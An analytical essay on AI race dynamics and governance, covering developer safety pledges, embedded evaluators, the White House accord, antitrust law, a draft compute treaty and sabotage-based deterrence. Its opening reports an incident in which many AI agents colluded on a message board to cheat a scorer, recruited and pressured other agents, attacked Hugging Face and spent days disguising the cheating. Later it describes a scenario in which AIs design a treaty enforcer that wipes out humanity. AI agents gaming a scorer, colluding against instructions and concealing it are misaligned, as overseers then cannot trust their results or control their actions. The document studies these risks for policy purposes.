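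Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by accident, which gave them a common interest in cheating. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed on part of the work. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressured them to volunteer.

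More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help the group. Wijk and colleagues believe the agents together reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the codes that counted as proof of success. But they spent days trying to disguise the cheating because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes, which OpenAI had not set it up to do. Although the hundreds of agents could share information and divide up the work, they did not correct this shared mistake.

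The incident is strong evidence that testing agents one at a time can miss what a group will do. An agent working alone could not have joined the attack, recruited volunteers or learned from a thousand others. The controlled markets that Tomašev and colleagues propose could face a similar risk, because when one agent finds a gap, all the others can quickly learn of it.

It is much weaker evidence about AGIs with different owners. About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI. A researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain some of the agents' willingness to help. The agents also faced the same scorer and lost nothing when another agent passed. AGIs working for rival companies might have different training and would often gain from one another's failure.

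The attack also differs from the production web, in which each AI does what its owner permits. These agents knowingly went beyond their instructions, so the incident is closer to what Hammond and colleagues call collusion. Greenblatt (2026) notes that although the agents tried to fool the scorer, they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. They warn that the model was often unreliable, may have described the agents too charitably, and was one of the models that took part in the attack. The 90% figure covers only agents that were already using the message board, and the tens of thousands that never found it might have been less willing to join. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, still called the attack a major warning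 shot and perhaps the last.

A more informative experiment would use agents from several developers, give them owners with conflicting interests, and let them discover a way to cheat that works only if the agents cooperate. If the agents cooperated against their instructions, owners could not safely rely on one company's AI to watch another's. If each agent obeyed its owner, the owners would still have to settle their conflicts themselves.

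## What developers have promised, alone and together, from 2023 to 2026

AI companies can try to end the race between them by promising to hold back. A company that promises to stop on its own can do so immediately, but it may lose customers to rivals that keep going. A joint promise puts each company at less of a disadvantage because the others slow down too, but somebody has to check that they do, and the agreement may be illegal. Anthropic first tried making a promise on its own.

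### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It set out a series of AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that each level of capability required safeguards to keep the risk acceptable. For example, a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon would need stronger filters and better protection against theft. If its models became too capable for its safeguards, Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the original policy, quoted in PC Gamer.

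The trigger depended on Anthropic's own readiness, regardless of what its rivals were doing. But Anthropic could revise the policy, and it had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep to similar ones.

Anthropic's policy affected at least one release. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold for biological weapons, so it released the model under its third safety level, with extra filters and tighter security. Eight days before the release, though, it had revised the policy so that this level no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model. Because Anthropic writes its own rules, it could comply partly by improving its safeguards and partly by changing the rules.

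On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0, which dropped the pledge to pause. The company instead promised to publish safety roadmaps, report on risks every three to six months and match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. It would delay development only if its leaders judged both that Anthropic was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense given the competition, according to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026). The company also blamed a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported. In the new policy, Anthropic argues that one developer pausing while others went ahead without strong protections "could result in a world that is less safe" (quoted in Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted*).

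That argument is strongest if the first AGI settles the outcome, because a careful developer that stops may let a careless one determine that outcome. It is much weaker if every AGI must be friendly, because a rival's recklessness doesn't make Anthropic's own system safer, and continuing to build adds another chance of failure. Anthropic can reply that it has to stay near the frontier of AI development to create safety methods that others will copy. But a company that had paused could still study its existing models, at least until its rivals' models became too different for the results to apply.

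Some critics say Anthropic employees had told them repeatedly that the policy bound the company. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider every AI company's safety promises worthless. They have a point about timing, because a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic dropped its promise because competition had made pausing harmful to it. In Anthropic's defence, it changed the policy openly and gave its reasons instead of keeping the pledge on paper and ignoring it.

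The condition about being ahead also makes a delay much less likely. In June 2026, the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI were about a week's progress apart, so neither company had a meaningful lead. If both had adopted Anthropic's new rule, neither would have had to stop, however dangerous its models were. This is close to what the race model predicts for a leader with a rival right behind it.

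Anthropic has kept revising the policy, which had reached version 3.1 by 2 April and version 3.4 by 8 July. Anyone relying on a particular commitment therefore has to check whether the current version still includes it.

### What the outside reviews found

Version 3.0 does give outsiders more to examine. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that deals with AI doing AI research, and said in May that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse and people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds up their work. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it alone.

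Evidence seemed to support this objection six months later, when METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, even though AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR then said that Anthropic appeared, from her reading of the report and the policy, to have crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

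Under the policy, Anthropic decides whether a reviewer is right. In the statement that ETV Bharat reprinted, co-founder Sam McCandlish promised new safety measures and an analysis of where the company stood against its policy. A reviewer therefore can't make Anthropic stop, but can embarrass it into explaining itself, which no one could do in 2023.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

In April 2025, a year before Anthropic's change, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards a model needs once it reaches a "High" or "Critical" level of capability. OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that real-world risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and confirm that it was not meaningfully increasing the overall danger. It also promised to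 remain more protective than the other developer.

The reasoning works fairly well for misuse. If a terrorist can already get instructions for a weapon from one company's model, a second model that gives the same instructions adds little risk. But the reasoning does not work for systems escaping human control, because each new system adds another chance of that happening.

The clause also lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards. Suppose a developer requires ten safeguards and a rival releases a similar model with four. The first developer could drop to five and still be more protective than the rival. A third developer with the same clause could compare itself with the rival and drop to five as well. None of the three models would then have more than half of the original ten safeguards.

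Companies had already made a broader promise together at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. Each agreed to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if the company could not keep the risk below that level. The signatories included American, European, Korean and Emirati companies, as well as China's Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai.

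However, each company chose its own thresholds, so one could stop at a level of capability that another did not count as dangerous, and both would have kept the promise. The companies were also supposed to publish their safety frameworks by a second summit, in Paris in February 2025. By March, about a dozen of the 20 had done so.

Breaking the commitments carried no penalty. In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of violating them by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing details of its safety testing. Google said it was keeping its promises, and nobody had the authority to decide who was right. Anthropic had also promised not to develop a model whose risks it could not control, and the conditions it later placed on pausing are hard to reconcile with that promise.

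### Amodei's three steps

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. Employees can't commit their companies to anything, but they are hard to replace and can resign in public. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto credits the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, with bringing worries about AI safety into the mainstream.

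Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, linked to the letter's website in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay he published on 12 September. He wrote that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months.

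Amodei had seen little point in slowing down in 2023, because models then were too weak to reveal much about the dangers. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models can deceive people and carry out long plans, so researchers could use the extra time well. He thought even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

METR's estimate suggests how modest that is. If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as it used to, returning to the old speed would delay a level of capability that is now one year away by another year.

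His plan has three steps:

- Each leading developer gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

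Anthropic committed only to the first step. Days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise. Elon Musk endorsed the essay but said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

Musk's version would not address what worried Amodei most. A company that keeps its best model in-house can still use it to build the next one, so the company's capabilities would keep accelerating while the public saw slower progress. Withholding a model keeps it away from criminals, but the model can still cause harm before release, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

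A slowdown that covered only the leading developers would also help those behind them. Open-weight models are three to seven months behind, so a six-month halt in Anthropic's and OpenAI's progress could let them roughly catch up. Amodei was most concerned about China, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wanted to combine any slowdown with restrictions on advanced chips and stronger protection against model theft. Those measures would not stop an American rival that refused to join.

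Mark Zuckerberg of Meta doubted that the whole industry needed to slow down. Other critics wondered whether Amodei was the right person to ask for it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead has an obvious interest in everyone slowing down together. Even if Amodei is right about the danger, this interest gives his competitors a reason to suspect the terms, and Karpf a reason to doubt that the industry should regulate itself.

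### Whether good practice spreads by itself

Amodei also thinks one company's promises can lead others to change without any agreement, a process he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he describes how this works in hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to mention it to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

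If good researchers prefer careful companies, caution lowers the cost of hiring. This is one of the few ways a safety measure can pay for itself even when customers don't care about it. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates praise the practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic. He also objects that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence to lead the race to the top, which encourages others to join both races. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that a company ahead of the rest can do more to raise their standards, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

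Practices that outsiders can see and that take little money or time should spread most easily this way. Publishing a risk report takes some staff time, and candidates can read it before they accept a job. Delaying a model for six months could cost billions of dollars, and few candidates would know about it. The evaluators' pledge is somewhere in between. OpenAI matched it within days, but it has been harder to keep than to make.

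In the same essay, Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. This promise is broader than the one Anthropic dropped in February because it covers stopping altogether, but it takes effect only if Anthropic's own beliefs change. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei does not explain how the company would find out that it was wrong.

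### Letting evaluators in

A joint slowdown is hard to check from outside, because a secret training run looks much like any other use of a data centre. Evaluators inside a company could read internal test results, talk to staff and see which models it was training. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who work inside some large banks.

The comparison flatters the AI companies, because a bank can't choose its supervisor or decide what to pay it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced the first arrangement on 18 September, with Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. The two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what evaluators should see, how they should report it or who should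 pay them. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use AI, which gives it another reason to stay on good terms with AI companies.

Disagreements over publication soon followed. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". But two people told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish (The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking to approve the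 full text of reports.

More than 200 researchers, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter calling for evaluators to have, at a minimum, broad access, control over their findings and protection from retaliation.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced much stronger terms for METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They still have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can demand narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

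Anthropic is creating three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest can carry out only narrow investigations and need its permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, started in the lowest tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Hugging Face was in early talks to become an evaluator too.

Redactions limit what readers can check in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study that METR began before the new arrangement. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the redacted material in general terms. Readers learn that Anthropic's AI R&D has sped up a great deal, but they have to trust METR about why.

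Evaluators can also censor themselves. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, but ended up spending six days there over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They praised the access they eventually got and stood by their findings, but said that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced their decisions about drafting and redaction.

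To protect trade secrets, the companies have also discussed barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. This could make a joint slowdown harder to verify. If Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to slow down, the most useful evaluator would be someone who could see both companies' work. Separate teams could verify the slowdown only if they used the same measurements and could compare their results, which would probably require an outside body to set the rules.

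In December, Mowshowitz judged that the companies were doing some good by letting evaluators in but had not provided the employee-like access they had promised. METR's terms at Anthropic come fairly close to that access, except that details of model design remain secret. Those details matter a great deal to anyone trying to work out why progress has sped up.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes its four layers of oversight. A company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and for signs that they might break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board makes sure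 the company fixes any problems.

Like AIs that check one another's work, these layers help only if they don't all miss the same faults. If the internal team chose what the auditor saw and the auditor wrote the committee's briefing, the three layers together could miss nearly as many faults as the internal team would alone.

The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". It contains no penalties and assigns no government agency to supervise it. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) calls this a light approach and quotes Trump describing it as "self-policing".

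Zuckerberg could sign the accord despite his doubts about slowing down because it does not require developers to slow down. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that, at the White House, he stressed the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended. Competitors can accept an agreement about checks more easily than one about speed, because a company can hire an auditor and still try to beat its rivals.

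In December, the signatories agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They would also aim for their board committees to meet by the end of January. An outsider can tell whether a company has hired an auditor on time, but the auditor's quality is much harder to judge because the companies have not agreed on what an auditor must test.

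The table compares the promises. The last column covers only the consequences set out in each promise, not those under any laws that might apply.

| Promise | Who is bound | What triggers it | Who checks | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's original policy, 2023 | Anthropic | Its models outgrow its safeguards | Mainly Anthropic | No penalty, and Anthropic can revise the policy |
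| Anthropic's version 3.0, 2026 | Anthropic | Its leaders judge that it is ahead and that the risk of catastrophe is significant | Anthropic, with some outside review | No penalty |
| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | OpenAI | A model reaches a High or Critical level, but a rival's risky release may loosen the requirements | Mainly OpenAI | No penalty |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 companies | A risk passes a threshold that each company sets | Mainly the companies | No penalty |
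| Employees' letter, July 2026 | No company | Nothing | Nobody | Nothing |
| Embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Applies continuously | Evaluators that the companies choose | Evaluators can report it, subject to redactions |
| Amodei's joint limits on speed, September 2026 | Nobody yet | Still to be agreed | Embedded evaluators, in his plan | Still to be agreed |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies | Applies continuously, with deadlines for setting up the checks | Internal team, outside auditor and board committee | No penalty |

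### Why competition law gets in the way

Amodei's second step requires rivals to agree on how fast to improve their products, and competition law exists largely to prevent such agreements. America's Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to delay their next models by six months, customers would have to keep using older ones, and neither company would need to cut prices to retain its customers. Courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal without asking whether it was reasonable. A company can be fined $100 million or more, an executive can be imprisoned for up to ten years, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

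Good intentions may not protect an agreement between competitors. In 1978, the US Supreme Court considered a professional society's rule against engineers competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners and make bridges and buildings dangerous. The case for slowing AI development is very similar. The court rejected the defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and anyone who thought that competition itself was harmful had to take the argument to Congress.

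Even AI companies that agreed on a slowdown because the White House had encouraged it could face lawsuits, perhaps under a later administration. In a 1940 case about oil companies that had propped up the price of petrol, the Supreme Court held that officials' quiet approval did not make the scheme legal.

Even proposing a deal in public can be risky. In 2006, the Federal Trade Commission took action against Valassis, a printer of advertising inserts, because its chief executive had signaled on a call with investors that it would stop cutting prices if its only rival did the same. A chief executive who announces "we will delay our model if they delay theirs" is making a similar offer, although safety is a more respectable subject than prices.

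Competition regulators have good reason to be suspicious when rivals cooperate. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had colluded over equipment for cleaning diesel exhaust. The carmakers had the technology to reduce emissions further than the law required, but used technical meetings to avoid competing to do so. AI developers could similarly agree on an easy safety test and assure one another that nobody would do more than pass it.

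Competition law still allows a good deal of cooperation. Developers can publish safety research, warn one another about attacks and slow down independently. They can usually set common technical standards too, since courts weigh the benefits of a standard against the harm to competition. An agreement not to sell any model until it passes a certain test would be much easier to defend than one not to improve any model by more than ten points a year. The test sets a minimum for safety that each company can reach as fast as it is able, whereas the cap on improvement restricts how good a product customers can buy.

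The test may not produce the slowdown Amodei wants. If AI keeps speeding up research, developers might pass the test sooner with each new model, and it would not affect models they use only in-house.

Companies could ask the Department of Justice to say in advance whether it would challenge a particular agreement. A favourable answer would give them some reassurance, but customers could still sue, and companies that sell worldwide would still have to satisfy competition authorities in Europe and elsewhere. Congress could go further by exempting agreements about AI safety from antitrust law. It could also set the speed limit by law, so that companies would not need to agree on one.

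## Binding rules: national laws and a treaty with verification

A law can require every developer to do the same safety work. Suppose two companies each need two months to test a new model properly. If only one does the testing, it falls two months behind. If a law makes both do it, customers wait longer, but the companies stay in the same order. In the growth formula, careful and careless developers then both grow at g − s, so the careful ones no longer fall behind.

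A developer outside the law's reach still gains by skipping the tests. If a friendly majority of AGIs can protect people, a rule that covers most developers may be enough. If a single unfriendly system can destroy humanity, the share of developers covered matters less than how far the best uncovered developer is behind the leader. A halt that binds 19 of 20 developers delays AGI by one month if the twentieth is a month behind.

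If a rule slows the covered developers by a fraction k and the best outsider is L months behind, the outsider catches up after L/k months. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that an American halt would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint halt by the United States and China, with no enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years. If a rule slowed developers by only a quarter, outsiders would take four times as long to catch up, or about two years under an American rule and eight under a joint one. These figures assume that outsiders would progress just as fast without the leaders, but many of them learn by copying, so they would probably slow down too.

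### What the current laws require

The European Union's AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, reduce serious risks, guard against theft and report serious incidents.

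These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model and order a company to withdraw the model. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law closely follows California's SB 53, and Illinois's SB 315 also regulates what developers do and disclose.

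A company with annual revenue of $50 billion could face a European fine of $1.5 billion, but it would take in enough to cover New York's largest fine in about half an hour. If delaying a model would cost the company billions, it has little reason to fear the fine. The published plan may influence it more, because journalists, investors and its staff can compare it with what the company does.

None of these laws certifies that a system is friendly. A developer can run every required test, describe the remaining risks honestly and still release a model that later turns against people. The AI Act also exempts systems built only for military use and applies mainly to models that reach the market, so a defence ministry's AGI could fall outside it.

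### A draft treaty to stop the race

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. Their draft treaty would stop anyone from building a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, until researchers had learned to make one safely. That might take decades. The draft limits the computing that goes into training:

| Training run | Rule |
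|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No permission needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it, and it may use only listed methods |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned, with the same possible exceptions |

The ban starts at a tenth of the computing that triggers Europe's strictest duties and a hundredth of New York's threshold. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train and would have been illegal under the ban. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it. They point out that countries have previously accepted limits below their existing arsenals. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the naval powers scrapped dozens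 of large warships.

A limit on training is useful only if inspectors know where the chips are. Under the draft treaty, anyone with more than 16 H100s (Nvidia chips widely used for AI) or the equivalent would have to keep them in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week, but would need two years to reach 10^24. Fifty such clusters working together could in theory reach 10^24 FLOP in two weeks, so the draft also bans research into training a model across scattered machines.

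Governments would have 120 days to find and register the larger clusters. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. New chips are easier to track because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them.

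Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so connecting the chips with slow cables would largely prevent training. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use and repeat some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. If they still could not tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

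### What happens when a country cheats

A country accused of violating the treaty would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If inspectors wanted to visit a suspected site, the country would have to let them in within 24 hours. The treaty's Executive Council could order more monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions.

Any member could go further if it had credible evidence that somebody was trying to build a superintelligence. If milder measures failed or there was no time to try them, it could sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware. It would have to announce what it was attacking and what would end the attack, and it could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. A country that wanted to leave the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters. After it left, the others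 could still attack it if it started building a superintelligence.

The council is a serious weakness because the United States or China could block a surprise inspection of its own sites. The two countries would be the council's first members, and it could approve these inspections only by consensus. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled the inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Convention's own council votes to stop it.

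The draft partly makes up for this by letting each country rely on its own satellites and spies. It also requires members to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum, so an engineer at a secret data centre could report it to a foreign government and move to that country with their family. But if China blocked an inspection and the United States still suspected it of cheating, the remaining options would be pressure or attack.

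### How cheaper training and open models weaken the rules

Limits on computing go out of date as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone with 16 H100s could train it in about a week without needing permission. Europe's and New York's thresholds have the same problem, since a model just above either one could be matched with a tenth of the computing about two years later.

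The draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. This ban is the hardest part to enforce, because a few people with ordinary computers might find a better method. Scher and colleagues reply that relatively few people have the skills to do so. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, so officials could interview many of them and track where they work. Governments could also cut off funding and publication, and most researchers would obey the law.

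Such a ban could be useful even if it were imperfect. If it reduced the yearly improvement from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.3, a hundredfold fall in the computing needed would take almost 18 years instead of four. But one discovery could shorten that time considerably. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer architecture alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2.

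Open-weight models are a separate problem because nobody can recall them. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many of them were open. The draft treaty would let people keep using these models but limit how much further they could train them. Every month without a treaty, developers release better open models, which are only a few months behind the best closed ones.

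New York's law does little about a hobbyist who downloads such a model and removes its safeguards, because hobbyists fall far below its $500 million revenue threshold. Threats against data centres don't help much either once thousands of people have copies.

The draft's permissions for using existing models may also be out of date. In 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think it obvious that these models could speed up AI research much. A year later, METR estimated that AI accounted for most of a doubling in Anthropic's rate of progress. A treaty signed now might therefore have to control how people run the best models as well as how they train new ones. Inspectors would need to check what the models were working on, which is harder and more intrusive than measuring how much computing a training run uses.

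### Deterrence by sabotage

Countries can threaten one another's data centres without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to sabotage any state that tries to dominate the others through AI. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

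The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* explains why rivals would act to stop a state's superintelligence project without waiting to see whether the state kept control of it. A state that kept control could overpower them, and one that lost control would put every country in danger. A credible threat to hack the project might be enough to stop it.

MAIM does not require countries to trust one another or agree on who may inspect what. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that it could slow both sides down rather than speed them up as a race does.

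Timing is the main difficulty. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that rivals must notice dangerous progress and interrupt it in time. Suppose they can recognise a dangerous project one doubling of capability before it succeeds, and need 60 days to confirm this and sabotage it. They have ten months to spare if capability doubles every year, but if it doubles every week, the project succeeds before they can stop it. Sabotage may also gain little time if it wrecks the chips but leaves the model and the researchers' knowledge intact.

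Mistakes under MAIM could also be disastrous. Each side has to guess what the other will tolerate, and could attack, perhaps with missiles, because of a false alarm. The draft treaty at least sets a numerical limit that both sides know in advance.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an unbeatable advantage. They argue that the threats will come whether or not anyone recommends them, so governments should try to make the standoff stable, for example by building large data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. This is a good answer to the charge that MAIM invents a new danger, but it does not solve the timing problem, because a country willing to attack can still find out too late.

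MAIM also does little about ordinary competition. A company that stays below the level that would provoke an attack can still gain by skipping safety work, and MAIM doesn't require any foreign government to check whether the company's system is friendly.

### Ending the competition without a world government

Bostrom's singleton could be a world government or a stable alliance. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, treats these as separate ways to stop competition from deciding the future, and adds a third, in which defence becomes much easier than attack. He uses the spread of farming as an example of a change that nobody chose. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but the same land could support more of them, so they tended to win when the two groups fought over it.

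People can sometimes restrain competition without a central authority. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They enforced the rules themselves. Countries have done something similar on a larger scale by limiting the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

Private information is one of two obstacles that make this harder between rival powers. A country may be unable to prove how strong it is without revealing something that makes it weaker. AI inspections raise the same problem, because the records that prove a data centre is obeying the rules might also contain military secrets. Assadi suggests that cryptography could one day let a country prove one fact without revealing the rest.

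The other obstacle is that a country may be unable to bind itself to a deal. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war, and divide a disputed territory accordingly. The first country's share makes it stronger, so it can then demand more. Countries could deposit money that they would lose if they broke a deal. That might work for a fishing dispute or a climate treaty, but a government that expected AGI to make it the world's leading power could consider almost any deposit worth losing.

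### An AI that enforces the treaty

Assadi also discusses "treaty bots", machines that rivals would build together to enforce an agreement. In principle, an AI could watch every data centre at once, apply the same rules to both sides and act before either side gained anything by cheating.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues imagine how this might go wrong in *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario from the AI Futures Project. In the darker of its two endings, the leading American and Chinese AIs negotiate a peace deal and design a joint successor, Consensus-1, to uphold it. Both governments think they are getting an impartial enforcer, but the AIs that designed it were pursuing their own goals, and it eventually wipes out humanity. The treaty ends the competition between the countries, so neither side has a chance to stop a bad AI with its own.

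Even simple enforcement software is hard to trust. The 2015 Underhanded C Contest asked programmers to sabotage software for inspecting nuclear warheads without expert readers noticing. The program was supposed to output "yes" only if an object closely matched a real warhead. The winner changed how much of the data the program compared, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass. A country could have used this trick to get credit for dismantling fake warheads while keeping the real ones.

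That was a short program in a language people can read. A modern AI consists of billions of numbers, and Assadi doubts that even advanced AIs would easily understand one another's workings. Countries could instead prove mathematically that a program follows its specification, but they could still misunderstand what the specification allows.

A more promising reply is to make the enforcer much less intelligent. Scher and colleagues suggest chips with a lock that stops them working unless several countries keep renewing their approval. If one country left the treaty, the others could withhold approval and its chips would shut down. The lock has no goals and makes no judgement about who is cheating. It would still need protection from hackers, and it would not affect older chips made without it.

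Assadi's last route, strong defence, does not need an enforcer. Until ships could reach them, hunter-gatherers on remote islands could keep their way of life however powerful mainland farmers became. If defence became that strong again, a country could insist on friendly AGIs and ignore reckless ones elsewhere. The threat of engineered diseases makes this seem unlikely soon.

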